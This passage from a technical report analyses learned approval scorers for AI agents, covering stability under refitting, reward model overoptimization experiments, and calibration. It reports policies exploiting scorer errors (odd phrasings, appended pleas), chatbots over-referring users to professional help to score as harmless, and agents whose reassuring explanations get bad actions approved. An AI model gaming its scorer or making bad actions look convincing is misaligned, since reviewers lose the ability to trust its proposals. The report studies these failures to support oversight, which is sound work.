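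### The scorer and the agent as a distribution map

For an approval scorer, θ stands for the scorer's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of requests, actions and decisions after the agent has been optimized against that scorer. The probability of seeing a particular request and an approved action a is

P(request) × π_θ(a) × q(a)

where π_θ is the optimized policy and q(a) is again the true approval probability. In most of the failures described so far, π_θ changes but q(a) does not.

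In the coin example, by contrast, the prediction changes the outcome but not the feature. Kim and Perdomo (2023) call this outcome performativity in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. Their example is a school system that predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives those students extra help. The prediction changes a student's chance of graduating but not the student's past test scores. Approvals would show pure outcome performativity if reviewers saw the score and relied on it while the agent stayed the same.

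An agent optimized against a scorer is closer to strategic classification, in which loan applicants, for example, change their features to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues model each applicant as maximizing a utility minus a penalty for changing their features. Training with a KL penalty has the same form, with the average score as the utility. Kim and Perdomo note that outcome performativity does not cover strategic classification, so theorems that assume fixed inputs do not automatically apply to an optimized agent.

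The general framework lets data depend on a model's exact parameters, but Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that people usually react only to the model's predictions. The agent likewise reacts only to the scores, so two scorers that give every action the same score lead to the same policy. Under best-of-n, they only need to rank the actions in the same order.

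The framework also assumes that a given scorer always leads to the same data. This holds if the developer restarts training from the base policy each time. If training continues from the latest agent, the data also depend on earlier scorers. "Performative Prediction in a Stateful World" extends the theory to such cases.

If the scorer can adjust each score level freely, a stable scorer is calibrated on-policy. If it were miscalibrated, refitting could reduce the log loss by moving a score to the approval rate observed at that score. The developer can also check stability fairly easily by labeling a sample of the current agent's actions, refitting the scorer and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality would require comparing the scorer with every other scorer, each on the actions of an agent optimized against that scorer.

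### When refitting converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

1. The loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most K times any change in the data or the parameters.
2. The loss is strongly convex, so that for every data point it curves upward in every direction by at least some amount c.
3. The distribution map has bounded sensitivity. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd, and ε is less than c/K.

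They measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. (They write β and γ for K and c, but β here remains the optimization pressure.)

The proof compares two scorers, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) be the best fit to D(θ), and G(θ′) the best fit to D(θ′). At G(θ′), the average gradient on D(θ′) is zero. Switching the data to D(θ) changes that gradient by at most K times the distance between the distributions, which is at most Kε‖θ − θ′‖. But strong convexity means that the gradient on D(θ) at G(θ′) is at least c times the distance from G(θ′) to G(θ). Together these give

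‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εK/c) ‖θ − θ′‖

If εK/c is less than 1, refitting any two scorers brings them closer together. Repeated refitting therefore converges to the same point from any start, and the scorer's distance from that point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Another theorem shows that every stable model lies within 2Lε/c of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the data barely react to the model.

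Refitting can fail without these conditions. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The paper also proves that dropping any one of the three conditions allows cases in which refitting never converges. This does not mean that refitting fails whenever a condition is missing.

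An approval scorer is unlikely to meet all three. Even for a simple logistic scorer, log loss is not strongly convex, because a single action gives no information about parameters that do not affect its score. A penalty on large parameters would fix this but also pull scores toward 0.5. When all the weights of a neural network are trained, the loss is not even convex.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample version requires a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies the related case of a model that is trained on one group of users, such as those in a pilot, and then released to a larger population that also reacts to it. In the worst case, the pilot group behaves as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. The paper's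 guarantees weaken as the predictions change people's behavior more. It assumes the reaction is continuous, and its case study concerns job training, not agents.

### How strongly the agent reacts

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) apply the framework to repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, developers collect preferences between the current model's answers, refit the reward model and use it to train the language model again. In Appendix D, they argue that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that training produces. The map's sensitivity is then generally not bounded as the theorem requires, so the guarantee of fast convergence does not apply. Refitting may still work in practice without that guarantee, and in their experiments overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds.

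The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty shows where this sensitivity comes from. Taking logarithms gives

log π_θ(a) = log π₀(a) + βs_θ(a) − log Z_θ

Suppose refitting changes no score by more than Δ. Then βs_θ(a) changes by at most βΔ. Z_θ is an average of exp(βs_θ) under the base policy, so log Z_θ also changes by at most βΔ. The log-probability of any action therefore changes by at most 2βΔ.

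With β = 5 and Δ = 0.01, no action's probability can change by more than about 11%. With β = 500, the same Δ could multiply a probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose two actions are equally common under the base policy and score 0.81 and 0.80. At β = 500, the optimized agent chooses the first action 99.3% of the time, but only 0.7% of the time if refitting swaps the scores. Wolf and colleagues use a penalty weight of 0.0001, or β = 10,000 in this notation, which suggests how weak the penalty can be. However, their rewards are not probabilities, so the scales are not directly comparable, and real training does not reach the ideal policy.

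If no score changes by more than Δ, the total probability that moves between actions is at most βΔ/2. Suppose any two data points are at most a distance R apart, and moving the parameters by d changes no score by more than Md. The theorem's sensitivity ε is then at most βRM/2. Halving β halves this bound, so a developer can in principle bring the map within the theorem's limit by optimizing the agent less strongly.

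Best-of-n has no such bound, since an arbitrarily small change in two nearly equal scores can reverse which action wins.

High sensitivity is most harmful when the scorer is too simple to describe what people want. Suppose an agent can write short, medium or long messages, and the base policy writes all three equally often. People approve 30% of the short messages, 50% of the medium and 30% of the long. The scorer can only use least squares to fit a straight line to approval as a function of length.

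The best-fitting line on the base policy's messages is flat. But if sampling error tilts it slightly upward, the optimized agent writes more long messages. In the new data, people prefer medium messages to long ones, so the refitted line slopes downward and gives short messages the highest score. The agent then writes more short messages, and the next line slopes upward again.

Under the exponential formula, each refit multiplies a small tilt by −β/15. The swings die out if β is below 15 and grow if it is above 15. At β = 25, they settle into a permanent cycle in which about 99% of messages are long in one round and short in the next. The average score is about 0.69 every round, but people approve about 30% of the messages. Further refitting never corrects this error, even if the developer always uses fresh labels from the current agent.

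### Refitting the scorer in the small example

Refitting works better in the example of routine and unusual requests. When the agent picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, people approve about 75% of the selected proposals that score 0.9. The developer labels many of these proposals and refits the scorer, which still cannot distinguish the two kinds of request. This lowers the score of 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves the score of 0.3 unchanged.

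The ranking has not changed, so best-of-16 selects the same proposals as before. Refitting again would return the same scores, so the scorer is stable after one round. It is also calibrated on the optimized agent's actions.

But no proposal now reaches the escalation threshold of 0.875, so people have to review everything.

Suppose instead that the developer lets the scorer see the type of request. The top score becomes 0.95 for routine requests and 0.50 for unusual ones. Routine proposals can run automatically again, and unusual ones go to a person.

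| Scorer used with best-of-16 | Top score, routine | Top score, unusual | Proposals that run automatically | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | All with the top score | 1.92 |
| Refitted, request type hidden | 0.75 | 0.75 | None | 1.00 |
| Refitted, request type visible | 0.95 | 0.50 | Routine ones with the top score | 0.70 |

The original scorer cost only 0.91 per request before selection, but it now costs almost twice as much as reviewing everything. Refitting brings the cost back down to that of reviewing everything, and the savings beyond that come from the additional feature. If the old log recorded the request type, the developer could have found the values 0.95 and 0.50 there, because selection leaves them unchanged.

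With reinforcement learning, refitting takes a few more rounds because the policy depends on the gap between scores as well as their order. When the request type is hidden and β = 5, the first refit lowers the top score from 0.9 to 0.765. This narrows the gap to 0.3, so the same β pushes the agent less strongly toward top-scoring proposals. Fewer of those proposals then come from unusual requests, and the next refit raises the score to 0.791. The score then falls to 0.785 and settles at about 0.786. In this example, each round reduces the error to about a quarter of its previous size or less, however large β is, so strong optimization alone is not enough to cause a cycle.

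### Stability without conditions on the agent

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a result that holds for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones. The paper uses online learning, in which an algorithm updates its model after each new data point. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round approaches zero.

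Their theorem concerns a mixture of models. The developer runs the algorithm for T rounds, drawing each data point from the distribution that the current model produces, and then picks one of the T models at random for each new case. On average over the data this mixture produces, no single model beats the mixture by more than regret/T. This sampling makes the training losses an unbiased estimate of the mixture's loss, which is why the bound holds.

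Random choice makes the result possible, because a single stable model may not exist, as in the example that alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one can be PPAD-hard even when it exists, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. In the alternating example, refitting on all past data instead of only the latest round produces models that approach one half, and their mixture is stable.

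The same change helps in the message example. As labels accumulate, each new round has less effect on the fitted line, and the swings die out. The scorer ends up giving every message a score of about 0.37, the approval rate when the agent writes all three lengths equally often. This scorer is stable and calibrated, but it gives the agent no reason to write medium messages, whereas a scorer that could fit a curve would give it one.

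The theorem places no conditions on the agent, but it requires the scorer's loss to be bounded and the developer to use an algorithm with a regret guarantee. Log loss is unbounded, although limiting scores to between 0.01 and 0.99 would keep it below about 4.6. Farina and Perdomo give suitable algorithms for convex losses and obtain faster rates for squared error and log loss with linear models. These algorithms would cover a logistic scorer on top of a frozen neural network, but not a network trained in full.

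A greater practical difficulty is that the developer must optimize the agent again for every new scorer. With best-of-n this only means scoring the candidates with a different model, but with reinforcement learning it means another training run. The developer would also have to keep each trained agent together with its scorer, because the guarantee assumes that each action comes from an agent optimized against the scorer in use. A single agent trained on the average of all the scores could behave differently from these separately trained agents.

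A version of the theorem also covers data that depend on the whole history of models, which would include data from an agent that continues training from its previous state. In that case the guarantee applies only to average performance over the period, so the latest scorer may still be miscalibrated.

### Calibrated predictions can be bad ones

Long before machine learning, economists asked whether a forecast could change its own outcome and still be right. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because they change the outcomes they predict. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that correct forecasts can exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find them efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to the predictions. He requires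 predictions to be calibrated both overall and across a chosen set of tests based on the features and the prediction, which is called multicalibration. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, he proves that suitably multicalibrated predictions are also stable.

He then shows that they can be among the worst possible predictions. His example has no features. When the model predicts a probability p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 otherwise. A model that switches at random between one half and a value just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. Always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, gives an error of 0.01.

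The result assumes that the features stay fixed and only the outcomes respond to predictions. Approval has two possible outcomes, as the result requires, but the features change when the agent changes its actions. However, the online algorithms behind the result allow features and outcomes to change in any way from round to round. They could keep the scores calibrated across all rounds so far as the agent adapts, provided people label the action in every round.

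The most accurate predictions are not necessarily the goal for an approval scorer either. Suppose a scorer gives 0.01 to sending an empty email, which everyone rejects, and 0 to every other action. The optimized agent would then send empty emails, people would reject them all, and the scorer's squared error would be 0.0001. Similarly, in Perdomo's example, predicting 0 is exactly as accurate as predicting 1, although a developer would much prefer approvals to rejections. Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting an outcome from steering toward a desirable one, and show that different losses express these goals. Minimizing squared error favors accurate forecasts, while minimizing a loss of 1 for every rejection and 0 for every approval favors approvals, regardless of the forecast.

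### What repeated refitting converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what remains after many rounds of refitting. He assumes that the average outcome for an input is the sum of a stable signal that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and b times the current prediction. If b is between −1 and 1, refitting converges to the stable signal multiplied by a constant. The predictions then rank the inputs by the stable signal, but their size also depends on the model's influence.

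If people's judgments do not depend on the score, b is zero. Hardt's result then implies that a single refit gives each action its true approval probability, however much the agent has changed which actions appear. This holds only if the scorer can represent those probabilities, labels are unlimited, and every relevant action still occurs in the data. The scorer in the message example cannot represent them, and neither can the one in the small example when the request type is not among its inputs. The exponential formula keeps every base action possible, but strong optimization can make some too rare to learn from.

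If reviewers follow the score to some extent, refitting can change the size of scores without changing their order, and this matters for how developers use them. Hardt's version for yes-or-no outcomes works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection. Suppose people would approve an action 70% of the time without seeing a score, and b is 0.5. Repeated refitting doubles the log-odds, and the score settles at 84%. An action that people would approve 30% of the time settles at 16%. Both scores match what reviewers now do, and best-of-n still picks the better action because the order is unchanged. But with an escalation threshold of 80%, the first action would now run without review.

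In principle, the developer could undo this effect. If the first scorer is fitted to decisions made without a visible score, the log-odds for the first action are 0.85, 1.27 and 1.48 in the first three versions. The second increase is half the first, so the developer can infer that b is 0.5 and recover the original 70%. Hardt's method requires accurate estimates and an influence that stays constant across rounds.

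The ranking of actions can also change if reviewers rely on the score more for some actions than for others. Suppose they judge a routine action for themselves and approve it 80% of the time. They would approve an unusual action 60% of the time on their own, but because they understand it less well, they follow the score with b = 0.8. After repeated refitting, the unusual action scores 88% and ranks above the routine one.

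## How far have predicted and actual approval drifted apart in experiments?

When researchers optimized language models against a learned scorer, human judges rated the output better at first. With more optimization, the predicted ratings rose above the real ones, and the output eventually got worse. Later experiments replaced the human judges with a large model to measure how the gap grows. A recent experiment with mathematics problems found no such gap over 100 training steps. The ratings in almost all of these experiments were for text, so they are only indirect evidence about approval of agent actions.

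### Comparing predictions with human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made an influential early measurement of this drift. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and σ(r₁ − r₂) is the predicted probability that people prefer the first summary to the second. If the second is the reference summary, written by the post's author, this probability resembles an approval probability, with the reference as the standard to meet.

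The researchers trained several policies against one reward model, an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization made people like the summaries more. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

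The paper doesn't identify a single KL value as the breaking point, but it reports how far several policies were from the starting model. Three policies that were trained against this reward model and used to collect more labels were at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. The policy that produced the printed examples of overoptimization was at 250 nats. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was at 18 nats, and people preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time, so a distance of almost 20 nats doesn't have to ruin the output. But that policy was trained against a newer reward model, which had already been trained on summaries from policies optimized against the older one.

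At 250 nats, the policy reused the same odd phrases for very different posts, as one would expect if training favors wording that suits many requests. In one summary, a man "stubbornly postponees" taking up gymnastics, and in another, a landlord does the same with a fridge repair. Many summaries end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but the starting model would hardly ever write this way, so historical calibration could provide no evidence about them.

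A separate test of the final reward models suggests where the pleas may have come from. The researchers took summaries of embarrassing stories from a forum not meant for asking advice and added "What should I do?" at the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the longer version higher in about 66% of cases, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model in about 25%.

Optimization also made it harder to predict which of two summaries people would choose. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, but on only 62% of pairs from the version trained on human feedback. Labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%. At least part of the reward model's drop therefore comes from the choices being closer, which would lower any scorer's agreement with labelers.

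Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for a chatbot at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first tested their reward models, which they call preference models, on comparisons held out from training. The models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. The researchers then trained a chatbot to maximize the scores and asked crowdworkers to compare versions from different stages of training. The chatbot improved, but by much less than the scores implied.

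Bai and colleagues give three reasons for this gap, including that the preference model overrated the chatbot's replies and that the two measurements used different kinds of conversations. For the predicted scores, the chatbot wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworker test the competing versions wrote every reply. Scoring the crowdworkers' own conversations removed a significant part of the gap.

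The third reason is that preferences between pairs don't always combine the way scores do. A score difference of 2 means a predicted win rate of 88%. If version A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points, the scores imply that A beats C 98% of the time. That can be false even if both 88% figures are right. An approval scorer that predicts approval of a single action avoids this problem, but a problem like the difference in conversations remains. Developers who compare the average score from training with the approval rate in use may be comparing different requests, so they need to score the same actions that people judged.

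The team had also seen overrated replies earlier in the project, when some chatbots recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much optimization for harmlessness, because a refusal or a referral is an easy way to score well on sensitive questions. The training data contained few examples of more sophisticated answers. An agent might similarly learn to propose only trivial actions, which reviewers rarely reject but which accomplish little.

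### Using another model as the judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained chatbots against the first model and scored the replies with both. If a chatbot exploits errors peculiar to the first model, the second should give its replies lower scores.

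The two preference models gave the chatbot similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers repeated the test with preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were more robust.

This test can detect only errors that the two models don't share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, who judged replies from the same chatbots. A shared weakness would leave no gap between the models' scores, as in the cases that Bastani and colleagues constructed. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the scores are right, though a gap is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

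In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies, which are smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the average gold score, which takes very little compute.

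After the experiments, the researchers rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs, and shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero. This calibrated the proxies on old data, as far as one scaling factor can. A gap still appeared under optimization, so initial miscalibration alone does not explain it, and recalibrating on old data would not have prevented it.

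The effect of selection follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. For any one question, it is erratic. The paper gives the example of a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

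### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues express the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural scale because a small change in the policy usually changes the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. The score should therefore rise linearly with d at first, as Bai and colleagues had observed through much of their training.

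The gold score behaves differently, and the formula depends on the method of optimization:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues fit a and b separately for each method. They call them α and β, but this report uses β for optimization pressure. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means an earlier decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds for very small changes.

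For best-of-16, the KL divergence is about 1.8 nats, so d is about 1.35. The table applies the formula to the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2. The proxy score is assumed to keep rising in a straight line with the same initial slope.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
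| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, best-of-16 achieves almost 80% of the largest possible gain, while the score overstates the improvement by about a third. From 1,000 to 60,000 candidates, the score keeps rising but the response gets slightly worse. The gain in score exceeds the actual gain by b times the KL divergence. Real proxy scores follow this pattern less neatly, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for them.

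However, their formula for the gold score, which they chose using data with up to 1,000 candidates, still predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with 60,000.

The decline also shows that random noise can't be the whole explanation. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would be the proxy score shrunk by the factor λ from Smith and Winkler's remedy, so it would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, for which the proxy's learned rules no longer work. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and apply this to answers that are already too long.

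KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning moves away from it in many small steps and needs far more KL divergence for the same effect. A distance of 18 nats is ordinary for reinforcement learning, but best-of-n would need nearly 180 million candidates to reach it. The two methods look much more alike at equal proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at a given average reward, human judges rated summaries from both methods similarly, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy farther.

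### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all proxies, while b fell steadily as proxy size increased. Small and large proxies may therefore look similar early in training and differ mainly in how soon the true score starts to fall.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped. Four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times did not improve it. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores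 was nearly the same.

The usual protection against overoptimization is a KL penalty, which in these experiments worked much like stopping the training early. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. Because the gold score stayed the same, this made the proxy score a worse forecast of true quality.

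Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm already limits how far the policy moves in each update, even without a penalty. Early stopping can also be valuable in itself, but the developer can't tell where to stop from the proxy score alone, because it continues to rise past the best point.

They could not find an equally simple rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They keep the gold-model design and the growth with the square root of the KL divergence, and add a limit set by the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true gain is at most

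τ √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2fM)})

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and f is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

The limit comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2fM suit a particular prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can at best pick the highest-scoring of those 2fM. If true scores are normally distributed, the highest of N scores exceeds the average by at most τ√(2 log N). Once the KL divergence exceeds about log(fM), further optimization can't draw any more information from the data. Aouad and colleagues construct a data set and a policy whose gain comes within a constant factor of the limit.

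Additional labels therefore bring developers rapidly diminishing returns. Doubling the limit requires quadrupling log(1 + 2fM), which means raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

The tests of this rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used for best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates, and the highest average gold gain at any n was recorded. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than all three alternatives in statistical tests. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the gold model's labels, and also under the exponential formula for reinforcement learning.

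This work complements the earlier formulas by predicting how high the true score can go, while Gao and colleagues' b describes how it falls afterwards. The researchers could find the best n only because they had the gold scores. A developer with an approval scorer would need new human decisions to find it. Each increase in the number of comparisons also added new prompts, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

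### Calibration during training

Gold-model experiments compare average scores, so they don't show whether a score of 0.8 still corresponds to an 80% probability after optimization. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this directly for mathematics problems. Their scorer, a 26-billion-parameter language model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without seeing the right answer. They calibrated it with Platt scaling on 1,024 answers from four other models, then froze it.

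The researchers used the scorer to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. A separate program compared all 25,600 answers with the answer key, but they did not use the results in training. For comparison, they trained a second policy with a softmax judge, which is the language model the scorer is based on. The judge's probability comes directly from how likely it is to choose "correct" or "incorrect" as its next word. The judge received the same prompt and calibration as the scorer.

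| Measured on the policy's own answers | Frozen scorer | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The frozen scorer's average stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout, and the difference did not grow. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as for a policy trained with the answer key. A policy trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

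The softmax judge didn't overrate the policy on average either. Its larger calibration error comes mostly from scores that were too low. So the experiment shows that the other scorer was more accurate, but not that the policy exploited the softmax judge and failed to exploit the other scorer.

The scores became overconfident when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The average score was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The scorer still separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. The overconfidence therefore seems to come from the choice of problems rather than from the policy learning to get wrong answers accepted.

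Base rates can explain why the error changed direction. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If only 17% were correct, and correct and incorrect answers each kept the same spread of scores, an answer with a score of 0.5 would be correct only about 27% of the time, so the score would be too high. On the full training set, a larger share of answers was correct than in the calibration data, and the scores were too low. The same effect makes a score of 0.9 less reliable for unusual requests in the small example. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard answers.

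The two researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the scorer. They trained one small policy once with each reward, and only on mathematics. The large gain over random rewards is well outside measurement noise, but a single run can't show how often a scorer of this kind would fail.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the small amount of optimization. The policy in the mathematics experiment trained on 25,600 answers over 100 steps, while Bai and colleagues' two preference models agreed until about 150,000 samples. Samples are not equivalent across experiments, but the comparison suggests that 100 steps may be too few. The reward also gave the policy little to learn from, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers to the same problem, all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

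*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trained a model to predict how well proposed changes in AI research would work, and used its predictions as the reward for training. This is closer to scoring an agent's actions than the work on summaries or chat. With this model frozen, its predictions became much too optimistic after step 64, so a shorter run could have missed the problem. By step 96, they exceeded the real rewards by about 2.0 points. The model's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. With regular recalibration on new results, the gap between predicted and real rewards stayed below 1 point.

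Another possible explanation is that mathematics has correct answers, so a policy can raise its score by solving more problems, whatever people's tastes. But an objective outcome doesn't prevent inflated scores by itself, since the research proposals had measurable results too. Zhuang and colleagues also found inflated scores on problems with known solutions when they kept only the highest-scoring of 32 candidate answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged over all of the policy's answers, which is a milder test.

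It may matter more whether the scorer can check the answer from what it sees. It can check the reasoning in a mathematical solution, but it can't see the result of a research proposal. Agnihotri and Kapoor's scorer showed a similar contrast on answers from other models. Before calibration, answers it scored above 0.9 were correct 87% of the time in mathematics but only 74% in programming, where it reads the code without running it. Many agent actions pose the same problem, because their consequences aren't visible in the proposal. Predicting approval can be easier than predicting consequences, since the reviewer often sees only the proposal too, but it still requires knowing what the reviewer knows and wants.

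The quality of the scorer probably helped too. It was about 15 times as large as the policy, while the largest proxy in Gao and colleagues' main experiments was only two and a half times as large. The softmax judge also avoided overrating, so the underlying model's size and knowledge are a more plausible cause than the scorer's special training. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that the policy may have improved largely because its scorer was so much more capable. An approval scorer smaller than the agent it judges would not have this advantage.

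## What if optimization changes what people approve?

An approval scorer predicts what people will approve, and people sometimes approve bad actions. If optimization makes an agent's bad actions more convincing, people approve more of them, and a scorer refitted on those approvals can have zero calibration error while the actions get worse. In a 2024 experiment, training raised people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. Later criticism has weakened that result, but companies that trained models on users' reactions have since reported related problems in their products. Developers can't detect this failure from an approval log, so they also need evidence about quality, such as what happened after an action ran.

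### Score, approval and quality

Each action has a quality as well as a score s(a) and an approval probability q(a). Here an action is good if the person would still want it after learning its consequences. Calibration compares scores with approvals, so it does not measure quality.

Let G be the share of actions that are good. If people approve a fraction t of the good actions and a fraction f of the bad ones, then

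approval rate = G × t + (1 − G) × f

which rearranges to

G = (approval rate − f) / (t − f)

An approval log contains only the approval rate. Suppose people approve 90% of the actions scored 0.9, including 95% of the good ones. If they approve 10% of the bad ones, then 94% of the actions scored 0.9 are good. If they approve 85% of the bad ones, only half are good. The scorer is calibrated in both cases, because the approval rate is still 90%.

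Optimization can raise the approval rate by leading the agent to take more good actions, or by making bad actions harder to recognize. It can also change people's standards, for example if reviewers start to follow the score (the outcome performativity discussed above).

Suppose an agent presents some proposals with raw test results and others with a reassuring explanation. Of the proposals with test results, 75% are good, and people approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so they approve 70% overall. Of the proposals with an explanation, only 50% are good, but people approve 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones, so they approve 90% overall. The scorer correctly gives proposals with test results a score of 0.7 and those with an explanation a score of 0.9. The base policy presents 80% of its proposals with test results, and best-of-n selection increases the share presented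 with an explanation.

| Candidates per request | Average score | Approval rate | Good actions | Bad actions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 70% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 82% | 60% | 32% |
| 16 | 0.89 | 89% | 51% | 46% |

If the developer collects fresh approvals and refits the scorer, the scores stay at 0.7 and 0.9, because those are still the correct approval rates. The scorer's calibration error is zero. Approval in the log rises from 74% to 89%, while the share of good actions falls from 70% to 51%.

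Sending the reassuring proposals to a person would not help either. With the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 8 for a bad action that runs, running such a proposal automatically costs 0.5 × 8 = 4 on average. Reviewing it first costs 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 8 = 4.4, because 85% of the bad proposals still get through.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

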